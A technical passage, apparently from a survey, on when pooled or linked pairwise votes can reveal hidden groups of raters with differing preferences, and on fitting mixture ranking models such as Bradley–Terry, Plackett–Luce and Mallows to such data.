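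*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) compares two hypothetical populations of users who rank six language models, A to F. In the first, 60% of users hold the ordering ABCDEF and 40% hold its reverse. The second is split evenly among ten orderings. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter gets 60% of the votes in every pair, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts A, B and C at the top. Those three include every user's favourite in the second population, but they are the three worst models for 40% of users in the first.

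### When the shares determine the weights

In the running example, the shares do reveal the groups if raters make no errors. Because p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) sum to 2, the limit for any mixture, all the weight must be on ABC, BCA and CAB; the other three orderings contribute only 1 each. Of these, only BCA places B above A, only CAB places C above B, and only ABC places A above C. Hence:

weight of BCA = 1 − p(A,B) = 0.30

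weight of CAB = 1 − p(B,C) = 0.25

weight of ABC = 1 − p(C,A) = 0.45

The argument stops working as soon as the sum falls below 2. If the three groups keep their original weights but make errors on 10% of votes, the shares are 0.66, 0.70 and 0.54, which sum to 1.90. Four groups that make no errors would produce the same shares if they were 46% ABC, 24% BCA, 20% CAB and 10% CBA. Asking some raters the same question twice would distinguish the two explanations, since 18% of answers would change in the first case and none in the second.

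Even if the analyst rules out errors, the weights are uncertain. A sum of 1.90 means that ACB, BAC and CBA have a total weight of 0.10, but the shares don't show how that weight is divided among them. ABC can have any weight from 0.36 to 0.46, BCA from 0.24 to 0.34, and CAB from 0.20 to 0.30. If all three shares are one half, the analyst learns only that each ordering is as common as its reverse.

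As items are added, the number of orderings grows much faster than the number of shares. Four items have 24 orderings, and therefore 23 free weights, but only 6 shares. Five items have 119 free weights and 10 shares. To get a unique answer from unlinked votes, an analyst has to assume that there are only a few groups, or that the groups have a particular form.

### Counting unknowns

Suppose there are K groups and each follows a Bradley–Terry model. A group has n − 1 free scores for n items, because adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change its vote probabilities. There are also K − 1 free weights, so the model has K(n − 1) + K − 1 = Kn − 1 unknowns.

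| Items | Pairwise shares | Unknowns with two groups | Unknowns with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

Two groups over four items have 7 unknowns and only 6 shares, so the groups can almost always be changed slightly without changing any share. With five items, there are 10 shares and 9 unknowns. K groups need at least 2K + 1 items for the shares to outnumber the unknowns.

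Having enough shares doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the equations are nonlinear and may have several solutions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, settled the question for two groups. They proved that unlinked pairwise votes on five or more items determine both groups' scores and their weights, except for a set of mixtures with measure zero. (A mixture drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in such a set.)

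In the proof, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the ten shares for five items as polynomial equations. They showed that if the equations have exactly two solutions for one suitable choice of parameters, the same is true for almost every choice. They then found a suitable choice and checked it by computer. The two solutions are the true mixture and the same mixture with the groups' names swapped. For each further item, the new equations are linear in its two unknown strengths, so the result extends to any larger number of items. They did not prove a similar result for three or more groups.

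A mixture can be identifiable in this sense and still be impossible to recover in practice. We can extend the four-item example with an item E that everyone puts last, and give each group Bradley–Terry scores with gaps of 6 between neighbouring items. One population has the groups ABCDE and BADCE, and the other has ABDCE and BACDE. Six of the ten vote shares are the same in both populations, and the other four differ by only 0.0012. A loses to C about 6 times in a million votes in the first population and about once in 800 in the second. Even in the second, it would take about 2,400 votes on this pair to have a 95% chance of seeing one loss, and if one vote in a thousand is a misclick, we couldn't use such losses to tell the populations apart.

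The theorem also assumes that the Bradley–Terry curve is correct. Unlinked votes contain no direct evidence about which preferences go together, so the analyst has to infer this from small deviations in the shares, which can be interpreted only by assuming a particular noise model. If the real noise has a slightly different shape, the fitted groups can be wrong even with unlimited votes.

### Longer rankings

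Complete rankings contain more information, because all the comparisons in one ranking come from the same rater. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved three results for k Plackett–Luce groups when each rater ranks all m items:

- If m ≤ 2k − 1, some mixtures are impossible to tell apart.
- If k = 2 and m ≥ 4, the rankings determine every mixture.
- If m ≥ 6 and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, they determine every mixture except for a set of measure zero. (The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.)

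The smallest case of the first result is two groups ranking three items. These two mixtures give the same probability to all six orderings:

| Mixture | Group weight | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both mixtures give ABC and ACB a probability of 26% each, BAC and CAB 14.7% each, and BCA and CBA 9.3% each, so no number of complete rankings could show which mixture is right. In the first mixture both groups like A best, but in the second a fifth of the raters like A least.

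Zhao and colleagues construct such examples by giving every item except A the same strength within each group. Only A's position then matters, and with three items its distribution is a list of three probabilities. Any four such lists must satisfy a linear equation. Moving the negative terms to the other side shows that one mixture of two groups equals another.

Zhao and colleagues point out a consequence for a published analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. The first result applies because five is fewer than 2k = 8 items, and the third does not because it requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the rankings just as well, although they did not show that one does.

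The gap between the first and third results can be wide. With eight items and six groups, some mixtures are indistinguishable, but they have measure zero. The three results do not establish whether such mixtures are also rare with six items and three groups.

Few raters will rank eight items. Zhao and Xia studied shorter answers, such as a rater's top few items or a ranking of a small subset, in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019). If raters rank at most their top l₁ items, or subsets of at most l₂ items, some different mixtures of k groups cannot be told apart whenever l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1. With two groups, neither pairwise votes alone nor rankings of three items alone can guarantee that the mixture is identifiable, however many items there are in total.

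Zhao and Xia also list four kinds of data that determine every mixture of two Plackett–Luce groups over four or more items:

- rankings of each rater's top three items
- rankings of each rater's top two items, together with pairwise votes
- rankings of every subset of four items
- single choices of the best item from every subset of two, three and four

The last format works even though no rater ranks anything. When A is removed from {A, B, C, D}, the raters who choose B are those who like B best of all four and those who like A best and B second. The probability of A first and B second is therefore the share who choose B from {B, C, D} minus the share who choose B from all four. An analyst can reconstruct the top-two rankings this way, even when different people choose from each set.

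Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length by training a small language model on simulated rankings from two to four groups. When each ranking covered only two items and there were three or four groups, the model assigned rankings to groups no better than chance. It recovered the groups from longer rankings.

### Any number of groups

The results so far assume a fixed number of groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) allows any distribution of tastes. It assumes that each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of those features. Raters differ in the weights, and each rater votes once.

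Pairwise votes cannot reveal the distribution of weights among raters. Suppose half the raters have weights β and half have −β. If the first half prefer a response with probability 0.9, the others prefer it with probability 0.1, so its pooled share of the votes is 0.5. The share is 0.5 on every pair, whatever β is. Similarly, if 20% of a larger population splits evenly between opposite weights, the pooled votes are the same as if that 20% had tossed coins.

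Opposing preferences don't cancel in this way when raters choose among three options. Suppose half the raters give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and half give them 0, 1 and 2. Every pairwise share is 50%, but when the raters choose the best of the three, A and C each get 38% and B gets 24%. Raters choosing at random would give each option a third. A single Plackett–Luce group could also produce 38%, 24% and 38%, but A would then beat B in 61% of votes instead of 50%. The analyst needs choices from many different sets to rule out such alternatives.

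Chidambaram and colleagues take the positive result from a theorem in econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012). One choice per rater from three or more options determines the whole distribution of weights if:

- the distribution's tails are not too heavy (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify)
- the features vary over a continuous range around zero in every direction
- raters' tastes are independent of the responses they see.

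The third condition fails if people choose their own prompts and their tastes influence what they ask.

They then simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and trained models on one vote from each rater. For the opposite personalities, the models predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when the votes were pairwise, and 58.4% for both when raters chose from three options. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options, at 63.4% against 65.1%. Models trained on more data with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite pair. Three-way choices therefore helped with the opposite personalities, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, and the groups were still hard to recover from a limited sample.

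Another solution is to collect many pairwise votes from each rater. The log-odds of each vote is a weighted sum of feature differences, so an analyst can solve for a rater's weights using as many sufficiently varied pairs as there are features. But this requires knowing the probability that the rater prefers one item over the other in each pair, and a single vote shows only which item the rater chose. Reward models can also use thousands of features, and no rater will cast that many votes.

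### Why the theorems agree

Some of these results look contradictory. The table sets out what each one assumes.

| Source | Data | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Xia | Unlinked pairs, any number of items | Two, with free scores | Some mixtures are indistinguishable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unlinked pairs, five or more items | Two, with free scores | Almost every mixture is identifiable |
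| Zhao and colleagues | Complete rankings, four or more items | Two, with free scores | Every mixture is identifiable |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One pairwise vote per rater | Any number, scores from known features | Some mixtures are indistinguishable |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice from three or more options per rater | Any number, scores from known features | Identifiable under the conditions above |

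Zhao and Xia ask whether pairwise votes determine every mixture, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether they determine almost every one. Pairwise votes do not determine the equal mixture of opposite tastes, but it has measure zero among two-group mixtures because it requires weights of exactly one half and scores that are exact mirror images.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not cover the four-item example because the example has too few items and its raters never make errors. Error-free votes would require infinite gaps between Bradley–Terry scores.

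Three options are enough for Chidambaram and colleagues but not for Zhao and Xia, because the first model assumes that a rater's preferences depend on how the rater weights the options' features. If A differs from B in the same way that C differs from D, the same weights determine both preferences. Zhao and Xia give every item a separate score in each group, so a group's preference between A and B doesn't constrain its preference between C and D. Adding features is therefore a strong assumption about how preferences on different pairs are related, which the four-item example leaves open. The assumption would be wrong for a rater who wants caution in medical answers and boldness in fiction, unless the features include the subject.

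### What disagreement on one pair can mean

An analyst may not need the complete orderings, only to know whether a split vote reflects lasting disagreement, noise or indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that even this can't be determined from the votes if raters must pick an option and no record links each rater's votes. A 50% share could come from raters who all answer at random, from two equal camps who never change their minds, or from raters who see no difference but have to pick one.

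Each vote is coded as +1 or −1, and three quantities describe each pair. The average preference μ is the expected vote, so if a share p of votes are +1, μ = 2p − 1. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance between raters in their own average votes. The fraction of responses that would be a tie, refusal or abstention if the form allowed it is α. Votes that can't be linked by rater determine only μ. For instance, if 66% of votes are +1, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90.

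Repeating the question reveals τ. If D₁ is the probability that two different raters disagree, and D₂ is the probability that one rater gives different answers on two occasions, then

τ = 2(D₁ − D₂).

In the running example with 10% errors, A gets 66% of the votes against B. Two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.45, and the same rater asked twice gives different answers with probability 0.18, so τ is 0.54. If all raters had the same preference and the split came only from noise, both probabilities would be 0.45 and τ would be zero.

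A tie option measures α directly, if people use it whenever they have no preference. It also needs far fewer votes. For one pair, Saravanan and colleagues guarantee with 95% confidence that τ and α will be correctly classified as above or below chosen thresholds, provided that each is at least 0.2 from its threshold. This requires about 240 votes with a tie option, but 3,800 repeated votes and 15,300 ordinary ones. These numbers are conservative. In their simulations, at most 64 repeats and 64 votes with a tie option per question were enough alongside 512 ordinary votes, although the simulated raters matched the model exactly.

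Asking a rater about the same pair twice doesn't show which preferences occur together. In the four-item example, every rater in either population would repeat their first answer. Telling the two populations apart requires votes from the same rater on different pairs.

### Average scores

Unlinked votes can also mislead about which item has the higher average score. Suppose 60% of raters score A above B by 2, and 40% score B above A by 4. The average score gap favours B by 0.4, but A wins 54% of the votes, because the logistic curve flattens out and a gap of 4 wins only slightly more of a rater's votes than a gap of 2. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that learning the average reward from anonymous preferences is impossible. This applies when the groups are unrestricted, but if there are only two Bradley–Terry groups and at least five items, the theorem of Zhang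 and colleagues usually allows the average to be learned in principle.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times the same rater must judge the same pair on the same task. A simple method estimates each rater's score gap between two items and averages the estimates. If Δ is the smallest difference between two items' average scores, this method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Better methods need only about log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

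One of the better methods replaces a rater's log-odds with a quantity that is always finite. If an item wins W of d repeats, the estimated gap is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where an empty sum counts as zero. On average, this equals the first d terms of an infinite series for the true log-odds, so the error shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the example with gaps of 2 and 4, the average estimate wrongly favours A with up to 11 repeats and correctly favours B from 12 onwards. With two repeats it gives the same ranking as counting votes.

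Asking everyone 12 times is impractical, so Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that varies the number of repeats at random, with most raters answering a few times and a small number answering many times. The average number of answers per rater stays constant however small Δ is, but the maximum still grows with log(1/Δ). All these methods assume that repeated answers are independent, which is more realistic for an AI judge than for people.

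### How many linked votes are enough

Mao and Wu (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, calculate how many linked comparisons it takes to identify k error-free orderings. They assume that the analyst can choose any group of comparisons and learn how often each combination of answers occurs. The number of comparisons per group must be

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1.

Two or three orderings therefore need two linked votes per rater, and four to seven orderings need three.

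If raters follow two hidden orderings, the analyst first finds a pair on which they split, such as A against B. A rater's vote on this pair shows which ordering the rater follows. The analyst then asks each rater about A against B and one other pair. Grouping the raters by their vote on A against B lets the analyst recover both orderings, pair by pair.

The four-item example shows why one vote isn't enough for two orderings, and the same construction works for more orderings. Six items in three neighbouring pairs, AB, CD and EF, can be arranged within the pairs in eight ways. Four of these swap an even number of pairs, and four swap an odd number. An equal mixture of the four even orderings gives the same probabilities for every combination of two linked votes as an equal mixture of the four odd ones, so it takes a third linked vote to tell the mixtures apart.

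Mao and Wu extend this to noisy rankings from the Mallows model, in which each group has a central ordering and other orderings are less likely, with their probability multiplied by φ, a number between 0 and 1, for each pair they reverse. For a fixed number of groups, noise level and minimum group weight, the number of complete rankings required grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so squaring the number of items, from 50 to 2,500, doubles the rankings required.

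Noise increases the required number of rankings much more. For k equal groups and a fixed number of items, that number grows as 1/(1 − φ) to the power 2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 when φ is close to 1. Halving 1 − φ therefore multiplies it by 4 for one group, 16 for two or three groups, and 64 for four to seven. Both results assume that the analyst knows φ and that it is the same in every group.

Discovering which orderings exist takes fewer votes per rater than working out which rater holds which ordering. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the second problem with Bradley–Terry groups of equal size. Their method has three steps:

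1. For each rater and item, subtract the item's losses from its wins.
2. Group the raters whose lists of net wins are similar.
3. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group.

With 50 items, the first step replaces a list of 1,225 comparisons, most of them missing, with a list of 50 numbers. This removes much of the noise but keeps the groups about as far apart as before.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for r groups, m items and n raters, the method works for almost all raters with about r max(m, n) log m (log n)² comparisons per group. With similar numbers of raters and items, this is roughly r² votes per rater, times powers of log m. They assume that each group's scores are drawn independently at random and that raters judge randomly chosen pairs.

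These growth rates are little help in deciding how much data to collect. With 50 items and 1,000 raters in two groups, the theorem's explicit condition fails by a factor of about 150 even if every rater judges every pair. The method may still work well on far less data than the condition requires, but an analyst would have to check this by simulation.

### Designing the data collection

Different kinds of votes answer different questions, so it helps to decide what the analysis needs before collecting them.

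| What the analyst wants to know | Votes to collect | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which item wins each pair | Single votes from random raters | Why raters disagree |
| Whether disagreement on a pair persists | The same pair twice from the same rater | Which preferences go together |
| How many raters have no preference | Votes with a tie option | Whether the other raters form groups |
| Which preferences go together | Several different pairs from the same rater | Little, if there are few groups and little noise |
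| Whether a rater has circular preferences | All three pairs in a triple, twice | Preferences on other items |

The easiest improvement is to store an anonymous rater code with every vote. Without it, ten votes from one person reveal no more about groups than single votes from ten people. Existing data may have few votes per rater to link. Aiyer and Shao note that in Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data, about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Two linked votes per rater can in principle reveal two or three orderings, but they are rarely enough to assign a particular rater to a group.

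The linked votes should include pairs with no item in common, since votes within a single triple would not show the difference in the four-item example. Fifty items have about 750,000 combinations of two pairs, far too many to cover. Asking every rater about one shared pair leaves 1,224 combinations to cover. This works only if the groups disagree on the shared pair, so using several shared pairs is safer.

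Rankings of four items are efficient because each one contains six linked comparisons, including three combinations of two pairs with no item in common. But a ranking is always consistent, so it can't show circular preferences. The consistent and circular raters in Birnbaum's examples, who have nearly the same shares, would be impossible to tell apart if everyone had to submit a ranking. Asking most raters for rankings of four and some for separate pairwise votes on the same items avoids this problem.

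Repeated questions and tie options can be limited to a random subset of raters. Repeats should come well after the original question, with the items in the opposite order half the time. The tie option should be assigned at random because offering it can change the other answers, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues found with an AI judge.

An AI judge's votes within one conversation are linked, but its earlier answers can influence later ones. Starting a fresh query for each pair avoids this influence, and votes made under the same persona or wording can still be treated as linked. This method reveals orderings that depend on the persona or wording, but not orderings that change at random from one query to the next.

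## Choosing and fitting a mixture model

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the analyst knows which votes came from the same rater. If so, the analyst can group raters by their answers. If the votes are pooled, the analyst has only the share of votes each item won in each pair, and has to search for orderings whose weighted average reproduces those shares.

The methods below suit a fixed list of items with many votes. They estimate a position or score for each listed item in each group, so they can't predict votes on a new item, such as a chatbot answer that isn't on the list. Predicting those votes requires a reward model, which calculates scores from the text.

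The analyst also has to choose what to assume about how the raters in a group behave. They might follow one ordering without error, vary around a central ordering, or share a set of Bradley–Terry scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures of Bradley–Terry groups as appealing in practice but "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Expectation-maximization for linked votes

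If the analyst knew which group each rater belonged to, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each group would be easy. If the analyst knew each group's scores, it would be easy to work out which group a rater probably belonged to. Expectation-maximization starts with a guess and alternates between these two tasks:

1. Choose the number of groups, and give each one a starting weight and starting scores.
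2. For each rater and each group, multiply the group's weight by the probability that the group gives to each of the rater's votes. Divide by the total over all groups. The result is the probability that the rater belongs to the group.
3. Set each group's new weight to the average of these probabilities over all raters.
4. Refit each group's scores, counting every vote in proportion to the probability that its rater belongs to the group.
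5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood, which is the probability of all the votes under the model, stops rising.

No round can lower the likelihood.

Suppose there are two groups of equal weight. The ABC group prefers A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.8. The CBA group has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3. A rater who votes for A over B and for B over C belongs to the ABC group with probability

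(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.64/0.73 = 0.88.

After the first vote alone, the probability is 0.8/1.1 = 0.73. Each vote of this kind multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

To complete the round, suppose 100 raters each vote on these two pairs.

| Votes | Raters | Probability of belonging to the ABC group |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 40 | 0.88 |
| A over B, C over B | 20 | 0.43 |
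| B over A, B over C | 10 | 0.43 |
| B over A, C over B | 30 | 0.08 |

The probabilities in the last column sum to 50.3 over the 100 raters, so the ABC group's new weight is 0.503. Raters who prefer A to B contribute 43.7 of that total, which raises the group's share for A over B from 0.80 to 0.87. Its share for B over C falls slightly, to 0.78. In the CBA group, the share for A over B rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and the share for B over C falls from 0.30 to 0.21. The log-likelihood rises from −130.8 to −128.5. Nobody compared A with C, so Bradley–Terry scores can match these shares exactly. With more pairs, step 4 would find the scores that fit best.

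This example is too small to identify the groups. The four answer patterns provide only three free numbers, but the model has five unknowns, so many different pairs of groups would fit equally well.

The calculation needs one probability per rater, not one per vote. If the analyst treats each vote as coming from a different person, every vote for A over B has the same 0.73 probability, regardless of the rater's other votes. The algorithm still runs, but the result depends only on the pooled shares and is subject to all the limits on what can be inferred from them.

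Step 2 also assumes that raters in a group share the same scores and make independent errors. If raters within a group have lasting personal differences, the algorithm tends to fit those differences by adding or splitting groups. Using known features of the items can reduce the number of unknowns. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020) use expectation-maximization to fit a mixture with such features in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*.

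### Local optima and interchangeable labels

Expectation-maximization can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a very different solution would fit better. For instance, two fitted groups may split one real group, while a third covers two real groups. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If only one of 50 runs reaches that likelihood, all of them may have missed a better solution.

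The starting scores must differ between groups. If two groups start with identical scores, every rater fits both equally well, so step 4 gives both the same new scores and the groups stay identical.

Fitted scores can also grow without limit. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data*, note that Bradley–Terry scores have a finite best fit only if, for every split of the items into two sets, each set has at least one win over the other. Small groups with few votes often come close to failing this condition. A mild penalty on large scores keeps the estimates finite.

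Group labels are arbitrary. Calling the ABC group "group 1" or "group 2" doesn't change the likelihood, so a solution with three different groups can be labeled in six equivalent ways. This doesn't affect a single fit, but an analyst who averages several fits has to match the groups by their scores first. Otherwise, if the two groups in the example swap labels between two runs, the average share for A over B is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 for both groups, instead of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other.

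### Separating the raters first

Another approach, used by Wu and colleagues, is to group raters by their net wins for each item before fitting any scores. Grouping them by their raw votes works badly because each rater has judged only a few pairs. Two members of the same group may have no pair in common, and random errors can outweigh the difference between groups. Using net wins reduces the random errors by a factor of about the square root of the number of items, or about 7 for 50 items.

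Shah and Song (2018), in *Learning RUMs*, use principal components instead, which are the directions along which the rows of a table vary most:

1. Make a table with one row per rater and one column per pair. Enter 1/2 or −1/2 for each vote, depending on the winner, and 0 for each missing vote.
2. Keep only the strongest components of the table, and rebuild the rows from them.
3. Connect any two raters whose rebuilt rows are closer than a chosen distance. Raters who are connected, directly or through others, form a group.
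4. Fit a separate single-ordering model to each group.

The method works because raters in the same group have the same expected row. Three groups have only three different expected rows, which three components can describe. Random errors spread over every component, so discarding the weak ones removes most of the noise. The sorting step requires only that each group have item scores plus independent noise. The noise can have a different shape in each group, so the Bradley–Terry curve isn't required.

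Shah and Song tested the method on simulated raters from 100 groups, with 30 items and about 50 raters per group. The scores had a standard deviation of 1. The method recovered the groups when the noise was 0.3, a level at which raters agree with their group's ordering on about 91% of pairs on average. It partly succeeded at 0.5, where average agreement is about 85%, and failed at 1.0, even though average agreement is still about 75%.

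In simulations with two groups of about 500 raters, the error rate approached 50%, no better than guessing, as the fraction of recorded votes fell towards zero. A simplified version of the theoretical guarantee assumes n⁴ raters for n items, or 810,000 raters for 30 items, although Shah and Song note that the proof can work with fewer. The analyst must also choose a cut-off for the components and another for the distance, but the suitable values in the theorem depend on the groups, which are unknown.

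Assigning each rater to a single group can exaggerate the differences between groups. In the example with 100 raters, the 40 who vote for both A over B and B over C would go to the ABC group, and the other 60 to the CBA group. The ABC group's shares would then both be 100%, compared with 87% and 78% after a round of expectation-maximization. This matters less when each rater casts many votes, because few assignments are in doubt. Wu and colleagues show that a few misplaced raters barely affect a group's fitted scores. They also use separate samples of votes for sorting raters and for fitting scores, so that the same random errors don't influence both. The sorted groups are a good starting point for expectation-maximization, which can correct doubtful assignments.

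### Rankings scattered around a central one

The Mallows model scatters a group's rankings around a central ordering. In its general form, a ranking r has probability proportional to

exp(−(α/n) d(r, ρ)),

where ρ is the central ordering, d measures the distance between the two rankings, n is the number of items and α controls the scatter. At α = 0 all rankings are equally likely, and a large α keeps nearly everyone close to the centre.

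One common distance counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. Suppose the centre is ABC and each reversed pair halves the probability. ABC then has probability 0.38, ACB and BAC have 0.19 each, BCA and CAB have 0.10 each, and CBA has 0.05. The resulting pairwise shares are 0.67 for A over B, 0.67 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C.

Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, a Mallows group can't represent a wide gap between A and B alongside a narrow one between B and C, because α applies to the whole ranking. But the Mallows group has fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when votes are scarce.

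The choice of distance also matters. Crispino and colleagues give the example of two people who rank five films identically, except that their first and last choices are swapped. The two rankings are 70% of the maximum distance apart when we count reversed pairs, but only 25% by the Cayley distance, which counts the swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other. Counting reversed pairs makes more sense for tastes, since each person's favourite is the other's least favourite.

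### Allowing for raters who contradict themselves

Mallows models usually describe complete rankings, but one rater's pairwise votes may form a cycle. Crispino and colleagues handle this by allowing for mistakes. Each rater has a personal ranking, drawn from the Mallows distribution of their group, and reports each comparison wrongly with some probability below one half. In one version of the model, this probability is the same for every pair, and in another it is higher for items that are close together in the rater's ranking. The mixture uses the first version.

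Suppose a rater votes for A over B, B over C and C over A, and that 10% of votes are errors. ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict one vote, so each gives the three votes a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The other three orderings each contradict two votes and give 0.009. The votes alone can't distinguish between ABC, BCA and CAB, but information from the other members of the rater's group can make one of them more likely. If the group has the Mallows distribution above, centred on ABC, then given these votes the rater's personal ranking is ABC with probability 0.62.

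The analysis is Bayesian, so it combines the votes with prior distributions for all the unknowns and produces a range of plausible values for each. A computer explores these values by making random changes:

1. Swap two items in a group's central ordering, and keep the change with a probability that depends on how well it fits the members' current rankings.
2. Update each group's scatter and weight, the raters' group labels and the error rate.
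3. Swap two items in each rater's personal ranking, favouring changes that agree with the rater's votes and stay close to the group's centre.
4. Repeat many times, and treat the later values as a sample of plausible answers.

Labels can switch between groups during the run, so Crispino and colleagues realign them afterwards. Each repetition takes time proportional to the number of raters, and longer lists of items need more repetitions.

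In simulations with a single group, Crispino and colleagues checked how often a rater's three estimated favourites were all in that rater's true top five. This happened for 73% to 100% of raters with 10 items, depending on the settings, and for about 45% with 25 items and about 50 votes per rater.

### Three groups of listeners

Crispino and colleagues developed the method for an experiment on electronic music. They recorded the movement of a cellist bowing a chord, turned it into synthetic sound, and made 12 versions that differed in spatial detail, pitch, volume and speed. Each of 46 listeners heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs, chosen at random without repeats, and said which sound gave a stronger impression of human movement. Only nine listeners' answers were consistent with a ranking.

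The researchers settled on three groups, partly because there were so few listeners. The estimated weights were 31%, 33% and 37%.

| Weight | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | Full spatial detail, but no changes in pitch or volume | The version with all features |
| 33% | Flattened movement, with changes in pitch and volume | Flattened movement, without changes in pitch or volume |
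| 37% | The version with all features | Flattened movement, without changes in pitch or volume |

The version with all features came last in one group and first in another, so a single ranking would have hidden a large disagreement. Crispino and colleagues interpret the 31% group as listeners who found changes in pitch and volume distracting. This interpretation fits the group's first choice, but its third choice was a sound with flattened movement, which kept both kinds of change according to the paper's list of stimuli.

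The nearly equal weights are weak evidence about the true sizes of the groups, because the prior favoured equal groups as strongly as 60 earlier listeners, 20 in each group, would have. The study had only 46 real listeners. Group membership also predicts a listener's ranking less well in the 31% group, where the rankings are more scattered. Swapping two neighbouring sounds in that group's central ordering gives a ranking 64% as likely as the central one, compared with about 42% in the other two groups. One listener in the 31% group probably ranked the version played through a single speaker among their top four, although it is second to last in the group's ordering.

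The model attributes every cycle in a listener's votes to mistakes, because it assumes each listener has a consistent personal ranking. No listener judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell from the data whether a listener would repeat a cycle.

*Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) describes another Bayesian mixture, this one for raters who give both rankings and numerical ratings. It uses Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce probabilities instead of the Mallows model, assigns each rater to one group, and treats the number of groups as unknown. The ratings fix the items' positions on a common scale, which votes alone can't do. The model also works when different raters judge different items, as in peer review.

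### Fitting a pooled table

When only the pooled shares survive, the analyst can look for a short list of orderings that reproduces them. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, call this the Mixture Linear Ordering Problem. For a chosen maximum number of orderings, they find the orderings and weights that minimise

the sum over all pairs of | observed share − mixture's share |.

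RUMRUNNER, the method of Almanza and colleagues, adds orderings as long as they improve the fit. The Mixture Linear Ordering Problem instead limits the number of orderings, which makes the result easier to interpret but much harder to compute. Without a limit, the best fit needs at most one more ordering than there are pairs of items, or 46 orderings for ten items.

In the running example, the observed shares are 0.70 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.55 for C over A. The best single ordering is ABC, with a total error of 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.55 = 1.10. Three orderings fit exactly, with the correct weights of 45%, 30% and 25%. The best pair of orderings is 70% ABC and 30% CBA, with a total error of 0.30, but nobody in the example holds CBA, and this mixture has no cycle. A mixture with too few groups can therefore fit the table fairly well while including orderings that no rater holds.

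Finding the best solution is NP-hard even for one ordering, so Aledo and colleagues also provide a faster method that alternates between two steps:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for the best orderings, stopping after a time limit.
3. Hold the orderings fixed and find the best weights, which is an easy linear program.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling, then start again from new random weights and keep the best result.

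Like expectation-maximization, this search can get stuck. If the search for two orderings in the running example starts from equal weights, several pairs tie with an error of 0.50. Adjusting the weights on ABC and CBA reduces the error to 0.30, but no change in the weights on ABC and BCA reduces it, so a search that starts from that pair may stop there.

### Errors that look like a minority

Aledo and colleagues illustrate the problem with four items, here labelled A to D. A beats each of the others 90% of the time, B and C each beat D 90% of the time, and B and C are tied. The single ordering ABCD summarises these results reasonably well, but a mixture of 50% ABCD, 40% ACBD and 10% DCBA reproduces them exactly.

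A mixture of 40% ABCD, 50% ACBD and 10% DBCA also fits the table exactly, so the table doesn't show whether the minority prefers B or C. There may even be no minority. The table would be the same if all the raters put A first and D last, half preferred B to C, and each vote had a 10% chance of error.

Knowing which votes came from the same rater would distinguish these explanations. Suppose 100 raters each compare A with D and B with D. If 10% of them rank the items DCBA or DBCA, about ten raters should choose D both times. If the votes for D are instead independent errors, each occurring in 10% of comparisons, only about one rater should choose D both times.

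The method is prone to this mistake because it assumes that each group votes without error, so it can account for stray votes only by adding another ordering.

### Results on simulated data and sushi

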